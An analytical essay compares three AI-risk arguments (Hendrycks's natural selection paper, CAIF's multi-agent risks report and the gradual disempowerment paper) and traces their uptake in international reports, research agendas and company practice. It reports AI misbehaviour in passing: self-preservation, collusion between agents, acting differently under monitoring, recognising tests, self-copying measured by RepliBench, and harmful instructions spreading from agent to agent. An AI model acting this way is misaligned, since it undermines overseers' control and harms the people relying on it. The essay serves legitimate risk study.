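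The *Time* article left out several of the paper's qualifications. In the paper, the third Lewontin condition requires only that different variants spread at different rates. In *Time* it became "the fittest variants propagate more successfully". Hendrycks defines a system's fitness as the degree to which it spreads, so this wording is close to a tautology, though it sounds like a law about strength. He also told *Time*'s readers that evolution would probably give AIs habits of self-preservation. The paper's appendix qualifies this by explaining that a selfish agent might sacrifice itself to save others like it. The article also omitted the paper's examples of animal altruism, such as vampire bats.

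The article added a better example, in which social media companies keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold people's attention and discontinue those that don't. No animals are involved and people do all the choosing, yet the favoured trait can still harm users. This fits the narrower argument that survives Boudry and Friederich's objection. Readers who used social media could understand the example from experience, although Hendrycks offered no data on how far the most addictive algorithms had displaced the rest.

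CAIS's newsletter, written for people with no technical background, grouped natural selection with traffic jams, overfishing and climate change as collective action problems, in which each person does what seems best individually and everyone ends up worse off. The newsletter also retold an argument by Katja Grace, who had compared AI development to a crowd on a frozen lake with treasure on the far shore. If running might break the ice, even a selfish person should walk. CAIS concluded that the need to race was imaginary, but that Darwin's laws were "unavoidable". These conclusions are in tension, because if self-interest already favours caution, careful companies needn't lose and selection among companies has less effect. The paper itself had ended more hopefully, saying that people could still "escape and thwart" Darwinian logic.

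By June 2023, the evolutionary argument was one item in a longer list of risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* has four categories and discusses evolution under AI races, after sections on military and corporate competition. According to CAIF's report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the survey deals mainly with competitive pressures on companies and states, although it views them in evolutionary terms. The focus had therefore shifted from competition among AI systems to competition among the people who build them. Hendrycks's textbook later covered evolution in a chapter on collective action problems, alongside game theory and conflict, much as the newsletter had.

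The longer list made CAIS's overall case harder to dismiss, because a reader who rejected the evolutionary argument could still worry about terrorists or careless laboratories. It also made the evolutionary argument less important. Hendrycks needed that argument to reach his conclusion in the original paper, but he and his colleagues could have removed it from the survey and still had a book-length case for concern.

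### How CAIF gained credibility through restraint

The Cooperative AI Foundation said in its launch announcement that it wanted its report to give researchers a foundation for further work and policymakers a basis for decisions. Many of these readers distrust talk of extinction. The report, by Hammond and colleagues, begins with what AI agents were already doing, such as trading assets worth millions of dollars and recommending actions to commanders in battle.

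They then narrow the subject to problems that arise only with more than one agent, and keep mostly to technical questions because that is their expertise. They promise to rely on real events, earlier research or new experiments, "not merely hypothetical speculation". Of their 13 case studies, three come from history, seven from other researchers' results and three from their own experiments.

The related-work section covers catastrophic risks in one paragraph, which begins "More speculatively". Hammond and colleagues put Hendrycks's two 2023 works there, along with *ARCHES* and Critch and Russell's paper on the production web. They call the stories of catastrophe in the last two "illuminating vignettes", but say they want more concrete examples "at a more modest scale". This tone probably reflects the intended readers more than the authors' own opinions. Kulveit, one of the 44 authors, had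 published *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others three weeks earlier, and its subtitle includes "existential risks".

The report also gives readers research to do, listing at least three directions for each of the three failures and seven risk factors, 40 in all. A doctoral student could choose one, such as detecting collusion between AI agents, without having any view about humanity's future. Separate lists cover the implications for safety, governance and ethics, so specialists in each can find their own subject. Hammond gave a talk with the same title, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, at a meeting organised by the safety group FAR.AI. He reduced the case to three steps, none of which requires an estimate of how bad the risks are: advanced multi-agent systems are coming soon, they bring qualitatively different risks, and too few people are working on them.

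The report's restraint makes it more believable, but not all of its evidence is strong. Its three historical cases, the German petrol stations, the 2010 flash crash and the Soviet Perimeter system, show that the mechanisms are real. None involves the advanced agents that are the report's main subject, and Perimeter didn't involve AI in the modern sense. Applying the mechanisms to advanced agents still requires a guess about the future, though a smaller one than Hendrycks asks readers to make.

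Some of the labels are also looser than the definitions. Hammond and colleagues mark four of the case studies as examples of selection pressures: the clashing driving rules, the shared lake, the petrol stations and the giving game. Only the giving game has successive generations of agents. The experimenters trained the driving models once and then tested them, and the agents on the lake didn't pass anything on to successors. Hammond and colleagues count training as a selection pressure, which may explain the label for the driving test but not the one for the lake. They titled the giving game case study "Cooperation Fails to Culturally Evolve among LLM Agents", although the Claude groups became more cooperative in three of their five runs. A reader who trusts the report because it is cautious may not check such details.

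Hammond and colleagues say they "almost entirely neglect" the possible benefits of many AI agents in their report, including help with cooperation and a wider spread of AI's advantages.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has since written more directly for policymakers. Its *New Memo* (2026) introduces a memo based on a workshop CAIF held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. The memo moves from classifying risks to setting out principles and thresholds for governing systems with many agents, and argues that current rules are not equipped for the risks these systems create.

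### How the Prague group's paper became a position paper

The Prague group's argument went through formal review at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences. Since 2024, ICML has accepted position papers, which argue for a view, usually about what people in the field should do, alongside ordinary research. NeurIPS, another leading conference, began accepting them in 2025.

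ICML's 2025 rules for position papers required authors to begin the title with "Position:" and state their position in it. Authors had eight pages for the main text and had to include a section on alternative views that answered at least one serious opposing position. Reviewers, who were not told the authors' names, judged papers on seven criteria, including support for the position, the importance of the topic and its potential to start a constructive discussion. Reviewers did not have to agree with a paper, so acceptance means that they found the case well argued and thought more researchers should hear it.

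Kulveit and colleagues released their 19-page version on 28 January 2025, two days before ICML's deadline, so any reviewer who looked for the paper online could have found out who wrote it. The conference version appeared in July and takes up 11 pages of the proceedings. The most visible change was the title, which went from *Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development* to *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

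The first title names a subject, while the second asserts that the danger exists. ICML's rules probably explain most of this change, since they forbade titles that only named a subject, but they didn't require a claim this strong. Kulveit and colleagues could have written that safety researchers should study gradual disempowerment. That claim would have been easier to defend and closer to ICML's own examples, which recommend a course of action.

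In both versions of the abstract, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process "could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence", so their conclusion did not become stronger. ICML also asked authors to identify their work as a position paper in the abstract, but the published abstract begins by saying the paper "examines" systemic risks, as an ordinary research paper might. Someone who sees only the title will think the group is more certain than its abstract suggests.

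ICML introduced another requirement in 2025, a summary for people outside the field. Kulveit and colleagues reused the executive summary from January almost word for word. The summary on the conference page for *Position* raises and answers a sceptic's objections that new technology has usually made people better off, and that people would notice what was happening and stop it. This is an effective way to write for doubtful readers, and it uses no animals, invented companies or rogue machines. However, the answers are short and rely on words such as "soon" and "eventually" where a reader might want an estimate in years.

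### One claim in three versions

All three groups argue that competition rewards those who cut corners, but they mean different things by it.

In Hendrycks's 2023 paper, the corner is the law. His loosely constrained agents avoid getting caught, or accept the risk "if the fines do not exceed the profits". This is almost a formula. Suppose that breaking a rule earns a company *G*, which it keeps whatever happens, that the chance of getting caught is *q*, and that the fine is *F*. Breaking the rule pays on average when

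*G* > *qF*

If a violation earns $1 million and the company has a 5% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $20 million for honesty to be more profitable. A regulator could use this version of the claim because it shows how larger fines or better detection would remove the advantage of cheating.

In *Time*, Hendrycks said that a company willing to steal trade secrets or deceive regulators will probably do better where this is lucrative and hard to detect. He dropped both conditions when he turned to social media, where platforms that refuse addictive methods are "simply outcompeted". That sentence also moves from selection among algorithms to selection among platforms. A company that replaces a dull algorithm with an addictive one is selecting among algorithms, which it can do even if it has no competitors, whereas a platform that loses its users to a rival is itself selected against.

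CAIF's version is the most careful. Hammond and colleagues write that competition could favour dishonesty or spite if people choose systems by how well they do relative to others, or if the agents' goals are directly opposed. Readers learn when the problem would arise, but not how often real markets meet these conditions. Hammond and colleagues are less careful in their introduction, where they state without conditions that agents which act and adapt on their own "will have competitive advantages" over systems with humans in the loop. They use this claim to explain why such agents will spread.

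The Prague group's version centres on the same point about humans in the loop. Here the corner being cut is human involvement itself, in offices, governments, art and even friendship. Nobody has to break a law or deceive anyone, so the claim covers far more of life than Hendrycks's does, but it is less specific about any particular case. Being "displaced" might mean bankruptcy for a company, dismissal for a manager or defeat for a government, and selection works quite differently in each. The summary gives no equivalent of *G* > *qF* to show when keeping people involved becomes too great a disadvantage.

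The three versions therefore don't confirm one another. Proving that lawbreaking agents earn more would not show that companies without human staff beat companies that have them, and proving that companies without staff win would not show that their AI systems are dishonest. The three groups can be cited as agreeing that competition erodes safety only in the very general sense that restraint can put a competitor at a disadvantage.

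### Does biological language mislead?

Hendrycks uses the language of biology most freely. He compares advanced AI to life, predicts that AIs could act as an "invasive species", and warns that people might become a "second-class species". The objection to this language is that it leads readers to expect things the argument hasn't shown. Readers know that wild animals fight, hide and cling to life, and once they think of AI systems as animals, they may expect the same behaviour from software that people design, buy and switch off.

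Hendrycks replies that selection doesn't depend on biology. Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about DNA, and the Price equation has no term for genes. In an appendix, Hendrycks applies the Lewontin conditions to ten kinds of thing, including scientific theories, languages, musical genres and car designs. He also traces the evolution of web browsers. Chrome spread because it had features people wanted, and its rivals copied it. Internet Explorer became slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack, so people stopped using it.

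This justifies the word "selection" but gives little support to the expectation that selection will be harmful, because many of the examples turned out well. In the browser example, competition removed the less secure product. According to the same appendix, accurate theories and fair, efficient legal systems tend to survive. Hendrycks does have a counterexample in Nazism, which spread even though it led to the deaths of millions of the Germans it claimed to serve. The examples suggest that selection can favour good or bad traits depending on who chooses and what they can see, though the flukes and lions make the bad outcome seem normal.

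Hammond and colleagues also use the word "selection", which they define as applying to systems "whether biological or artificial". But when they discuss dispositions such as spite, they warn against treating AI systems as people. The Prague group's summary avoids this problem almost entirely by discussing incentives, taxes and jobs, which readers can judge without deciding whether a computer program is like an animal.

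### What readers accepted

Some readers took *Gradual Disempowerment* seriously but accepted only part of its argument. Davidson answered it at length in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he calls it "a useful lens" on the dangers of concentrated power and misalignment but denies that it is an important separate risk. A commenter on a LessWrong post, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agreed that there was a problem but thought it "not really an existential threat by itself". Both accept that people might lose influence in the way the paper describes, but not the claim of existential risk that ICML's rules helped to put in its title.

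Another commenter on the same post accepted the prediction but thought losing power was fine as long as a better and smarter system replaced human control. The commenter was glad to have a great paper to point to, but this kind of praise raises a paper's reputation without adding support for its main conclusion.

CAIS had nearly the opposite experience in 2023. Its signatories accepted the alarming conclusion that extinction was a risk worth a global effort, without endorsing Hendrycks's reason for it. One newsletter reader did take up the reasoning, and asked whether changing the pressures that reward AI behaviour might work better than aligning particular systems. The reader suggested a heavy tax on AI that does a job by itself and a lighter one on AI that helps a person do it. The reply pointed out that American tax law tended to do the reverse, since a company that automated a worker's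 job would typically pay less tax. The exchange was about incentives, and readers could follow it without knowing Lewontin's work.

CAIF asked its readers to accept less than the other groups asked of theirs. Anyone who agrees that groups of agents need more study has accepted most of what the report proposes, whether they expect minor failures such as double-booked restaurants or catastrophes such as war. This makes support for CAIF the easiest to win, but also the hardest to interpret, because it doesn't show how serious supporters think the risks are.

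These comments come from a few people who chose to write, so they may not reflect what most readers thought. Still, the milder claim was possible in each case, and some thoughtful readers preferred it.

### From a shared sentence to a named company

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has since become more willing to judge particular companies. In late 2025, its *AI Safety Newsletter* (*AISN*) *#66* announced a public dashboard that rates leading AI models on capability and safety. In early 2026, *AISN #69* reported that Anthropic had removed "a core safety commitment", its promise to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous.

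The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) headlined issue 86 of its *AI Safety Newsletter*, dated 24 November 2026, "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the 2023 statement, which accused nobody.

The accusation fits what Hendrycks wrote in his textbook about Anthropic joining the commercial race, but criticizing one company is an odd remedy for a structural problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is to ask what would have happened if one actor had behaved differently. If Anthropic stopped, its competitors would presumably carry on and might gain its customers. Criticism of one company reduces the danger only if it changes what the others stand to gain. This criticism had some chance of doing so because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. If investors paid less for a company with a reputation for recklessness, its rivals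 would have a financial reason to be careful too.

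## Where the arguments were taken up, and how far

People can find an argument persuasive and still do nothing about it. Evidence that organisations took up the arguments about multi-agent risk, selection and gradual disempowerment comes at four levels, from weakest to strongest:

- Citation: a document refers to one of the main texts.
- Category: a document treats the danger as a separate kind of risk.
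- Programme: an organisation assigns people or money to the danger.
- Decision: someone changes a rule, a test or a product release because of it.

An organisation can reach a stronger level without passing through the weaker ones. For example, a company might limit contact between its agents after an embarrassing failure without having read any of the reports.

### The International AI Safety Reports

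The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain started a regular scientific review of the risks of general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review makes no policy recommendations, so its citations and risk categories are the only evidence it offers of how far the arguments were taken up.

The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, the same month as *Gradual Disempowerment* and shortly before CAIF's report. It distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control. In the passive kind, people hand decisions to systems that are too fast or complex to supervise, or they trust the systems and stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. This is close to the Prague group's argument, but the report cites a book by Stuart Russell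 and the 2023 paper by Critch and Russell for it. The rest of the section covers active loss of control, and the report notes that the passive kind had received "particularly limited study".

The 2025 report also cites Hendrycks's paper on natural selection as one of four works that describe how loss of control might lead to catastrophe. It mildly criticizes them by saying they do so only "in broad strokes".

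A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gave multi-agent systems their own heading. They cite CAIF's report for the ways agents can spread errors to one another or collude, and add that agents built on the same model may fail together. They also say there is little evidence of such failures in deployed systems. The heading is in a chapter on malfunctions, which fits some of CAIF's examples poorly, since two vending-machine agents that hold their price at $2.15 are doing what their owners would want.

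Bengio and colleagues set passive loss of control aside in a footnote and refer readers to a section on human autonomy, which is mostly about individuals. It cites a study in which clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. Near the end of the section, Bengio and colleagues consider whether such effects could accumulate across the economy, politics and society, a possibility they call "highly speculative". They discuss falling wages in a different section. They therefore cover several parts of the Prague group's argument, but mostly separately, whereas the argument depends on losses in one area worsening losses in the others.

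The selection argument was taken up less. In the section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues cite Hendrycks's paper as one of six works supporting a statement unrelated to evolution, that imagined scenarios differ in severity, extent and speed.

The 2026 writing group knew these arguments, though it gave them limited treatment. Its members included David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their critic Tom Davidson. Hammond and Hendrycks were informal reviewers.

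### The Singapore Consensus and official guidance

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gave both multi-agent risk and gradual disempowerment more prominence. It is a non-binding research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and it came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026.

Citing Kulveit and colleagues, the main report calls for new institutions to avoid gradual disempowerment through "AI economic competition and cultural displacement". Its suggestions include better markets for AI agents, systems for tracking their reputations, and bodies that advise on how they should behave. These might stop agents from cheating one another, but they would do little for workers whose labour had lost its value. To address that problem, Kulveit and colleagues proposed taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic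 procedures.

A companion report by Casper and Mindermann sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is "multi-agent stability", a system's ability to withstand failures that arise from interactions even when every agent has passed its own tests. They ask developers to set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and ask the organisations that use agents to test them together. They cite CAIF's report under three of the ten principles, partly for its point that commercial secrecy makes it hard for companies to test their agents against one another's.

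The companion report also describes official documents that name multi-agent risk:

- In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treated multi-agent threats as a distinct area when it asked the public for information on the security of AI agents.
- Several national cybersecurity agencies warned in joint guidance about unexpected group behaviour and failures that spread from agent to agent.
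- Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warned that coordination between agents can have unpredictable results.
- The Chinese standards committee TC260 listed false information that spreads between agents, conflicts that end in deadlock, and overloaded resources.

This is good evidence that official bodies now recognize multi-agent risk as a category. It is much weaker evidence that they have made decisions about it, because NIST's document is a request for information and TC260's is a research report. TC260 is also drafting a specification for agent safety, which could have more practical effect, but the draft covers a single agent's perception, planning, memory and actions.

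### What AI companies have done

Five researchers at Google DeepMind wrote the fullest account of the problem from inside an AI company, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of more limited agents. One agent might gather company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinator assigns the work and writes the final report. If no agent could produce the report alone, testing each one separately would not reveal what the group could do. There might also be no clear moment when the network became generally intelligent.

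Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. The agents' market would be cut off from the open internet and real financial systems. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check the results before they took effect. The paper cites CAIF's report on collusion and coordination failures. Its framework is meant for a large future network of agents, so it adopts multi-agent risk as a category but doesn't show that Google DeepMind tests its own products for it. The company's support for CAIF's 2026 grant call is evidence of a programme in this area.

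Pre-release tests seem to have changed less. Bengio and colleagues write that most leading developers check new models for abilities that could help them escape human control, such as deceiving people, recognising a test and copying themselves. A single system can do each of these things. Meta's 2026 safety policy appears similar from the summary in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), with examples that include automating AI research and behaving differently under monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues say that the methods in routine use were mostly designed for one powerful system. These sources don't rule out tests of interactions between agents at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but they give no example of a company delaying a model because of how it behaved among other companies' agents.

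Outside release decisions, companies do study interactions. Casper and Mindermann describe Microsoft's tests of a large network of agents. Microsoft found harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent like a computer worm, and attacks that passed through a chain of agents undetected by any of them. OpenAI told NIST that incidents might result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls" rather than from one faulty part.

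Some companies have also built limits into their products. Anthropic's service for managing agents restricts how many can run at once and how far they can pass work down a chain. If each agent can delegate to five others, a bad instruction can reach at most 6 agents, including the first, after one step of delegation and 156 (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) after three. Tencent runs each agent on its own operating-system kernel (the core software that controls a computer), so that a failure in one does not bring down the others.

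These limits are actual decisions by companies, but they have two weaknesses as evidence of CAIF's influence. First, companies have other reasons to adopt them, such as avoiding the computing power wasted by runaway delegation. Second, they apply to agents on a single company's platform. Guidance from the Australian research group Gradient Institute is similarly limited. Its *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", but addresses organisations that control every agent involved. No organisation has that control when agents from rival firms interact in a market.

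### A career problem and a research category

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major global problems, has published a profile of gradual disempowerment. It restates the Prague group's argument in six claims, names ACS as a place to work on the problem, and calls for more research. It labels the profile "exploratory" and says it is very uncertain how likely the danger is. It also lists objections, including that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, that no good solution may exist, and that a world run by benevolent AI might turn out well.

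In the profile's example of how people at the top might lose control, a company's directors try to overrule their AI adviser, and the share price plunges because the adviser had the better strategy. This partly answers Davidson's question about how leaders could lose power while AI systems remained obedient, but the directors lose power to shareholders, who are still people. The profile is evidence that the problem is recognised as a category, and it could lead to programmes if readers change careers because of it. 80,000 Hours also lists Coefficient Giving as a place to work on the problem, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder.

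Academic researchers have also adopted the idea, though often in modified form. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites Kulveit and colleagues on how quickly people might lose control, and contrasts a quick takeover with threats that build up until a trigger causes control to fail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines "gradual loss of control" in much the same way, with a critical event at the end. The trigger comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on "accumulative" risk. The Prague group's argument doesn't require a trigger. In the hypothetical country where wages collapse, workers lose their influence without a final crisis.

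Researchers can look for weak points that might set off a crisis if one is coming, but otherwise they need to measure a slow trend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* takes the second approach and suggests long-term studies and forecasting methods to detect a loss of human authority over weapons before it is complete.

### CAIF's memo with the Brookings Institution

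CAIF has tried to move from categories to decisions. In September 2026 it announced *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, the memo from its Paris workshop with the Brookings Institution. The memo recommends five kinds of action:

- Identify agents through standard IDs and registries.
- Evaluate how they behave with other systems, including whether they collude.
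- Monitor them continuously, with automatic containment when something goes wrong.
- Report incidents before they spread.
- Use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward cooperation.

Purchasing rules may be the quickest of these to adopt, because a government department can often refuse to buy untested agents without a new law. But the evaluations must exist before a department can require them.

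The memo is better evidence of CAIF's aims than of its influence, because CAIF helped to produce it. Brookings's participation and the range of people who attended are stronger evidence of its influence. *When AI Agents Meet*, CAIF's page for a follow-up seminar, says the workshop brought together 40 experts. One speaker at the seminar, Sebastian Hallensleben, works with the European standards committee on AI. That gives CAIF access to people who write standards, but no standard has yet resulted.

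Many of the people involved already knew the subject. Joel Leibo, who commented on drafts of the memo, co-wrote CAIF's 2025 report, and another commenter, Zhijing Jin, co-wrote the study of AI agents sharing a lake. Patricia Paskov commented on the memo, spoke at the seminar and was in the writing group for the 2026 international report. The same people can therefore account for several apparent signs of uptake.

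### What citation counts can show

Citation counts can be misleading, as the 2026 international report shows. In its section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues cite Hendrycks's natural selection paper once and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* four times. For comparison, they cite Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which is about how a single system can acquire unwanted goals, three times.

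By that count, CAIS's survey is the most influential of the three. It contains a section on evolution that draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, but Bengio and colleagues don't cite the survey for the selection argument. Their four citations concern the revival of old worries about AI, the range of possible outcomes, people's motives for giving up control, and a chatbot that threatened a user. All three citations of the paper by Ngo and colleagues concern its subject, misalignment. One of its authors, Sören Mindermann, was scientific adviser to Bengio for the 2026 report, which may have made the paper more familiar to the writers.

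Citation totals from an index such as Google Scholar have the same weakness on a larger scale. They count a paper that rejects an argument the same as one that builds on it, so Boudry and Friederich's rebuttal adds to Hendrycks's total. They also favour older papers, and Hendrycks's paper had almost two years to collect citations before the CAIF and Prague reports came out. CAIF's report, for its part, has 44 authors who can cite it in their own work. A high total would show that many researchers had heard of a text, but not that they accepted it or that anyone outside research had acted on it.

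### Tracing influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for accidents also works for a report: what would later documents look like if it had never appeared?

Most of the official guidance would probably have been much the same without this research. Casper and Mindermann report that companies released far more AI agents in 2025 than before, and that in early 2026 OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. China's industry ministry then warned of security flaws in OpenClaw. Its officials were responding to a product that people were already using, and they didn't need a theory of multi-agent risk to notice it. Engineers who run large computer networks have also long worried about spreading errors, deadlock and overload.

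Collusion is a better marker of CAIF's influence, because someone looking only for technical faults could easily miss it. Bengio and colleagues, Casper and Mindermann, and Tomašev and colleagues all cite CAIF's report when they mention collusion. Casper and Mindermann's summaries of the four official documents don't mention it. The marker is imperfect because economists had studied price-fixing by computer programs for years. Still, the pattern suggests that CAIF influenced researchers who write about agents more than it influenced government agencies.

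The Prague group's influence is harder to separate from that of its predecessors. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Critch and Russell had already described "a gradual handing-over of control" driven by competition, and say that this category matches their own. The 2025 international report described passive loss of control without their work. The group's clearest contribution is the name "gradual disempowerment". The Singapore Consensus warns of "gradual human disempowerment" and cites their paper. The name also made it easier for 80,000 Hours to present the subject as a problem that someone could choose to work on.

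Some influence passed through people rather than documents. Hendrycks contributed to the Singapore Consensus, as did Jaan Tallinn, who has funded both CAIS and ACS, and Alan Chan, the second author of CAIF's report. A citation there could mean that the lead writers found the cited report useful or that a contributor suggested it. Either would be influence, but the second would be weaker evidence that the argument had persuaded people outside the original circle.

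### How selection compares

The table shows the clearest evidence for each argument at each level.

| | Multi-agent risk | Gradual disempowerment | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | The 2026 international report, the Singapore Consensus and Google DeepMind researchers | The Singapore Consensus and papers on loss of control | Both international reports |
| Category | The Singapore Consensus and official guidance | The Singapore Consensus and 80,000 Hours | Biologists' work on "evolvable AI" |
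| Programme | CAIF's grant call with Google DeepMind and a British government agency | Larger grants to ACS | Publicly funded research by a few biologists |
| Decision | Product limits, with no known link to CAIF | None known | None known |

The selection argument has been taken up least outside biology, even though Hendrycks published first. CAIF's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* urges researchers to consider the "longer-term evolution" of AI systems as well as the immediate causes of their misbehaviour. Casper and Mindermann took miscoordination, conflict and collusion from that report for their principle on multi-agent stability but left out selection. The 80,000 Hours profile gives selection one clause, about "fierce Darwinian competition" among future digital agents, and lists Hendrycks's paper only as further reading.

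Much of Hendrycks's case also works without evolution. The 2025 international report explains why companies might delegate too much by competitive pressure alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes a similar approach in its section on the erosion of control. It describes a series of sensible decisions to save time or money, after which a country can no longer remove AI from its economy or army without great harm. That argument doesn't depend on the Lewontin conditions. If competitive pressure is enough to justify a safety rule, officials have little reason to rely on the more disputed claim that evolution favours selfish AI.

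Engineers can also do more about multi-agent risk than about selection risk. They can limit delegation now and check whether errors spread less far. To measure selection, they would need to follow several generations of systems, which is why, in July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed keeping ancestry records.

The nearest thing to an official test for selection was RepliBench, a set of tasks that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025 to measure whether a single model could copy itself without help. Bengio and colleagues show results for two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other steps. A test of selection would also have to let different versions copy themselves for several rounds, then check whether the copies kept their differences and whether those differences affected which versions survived.
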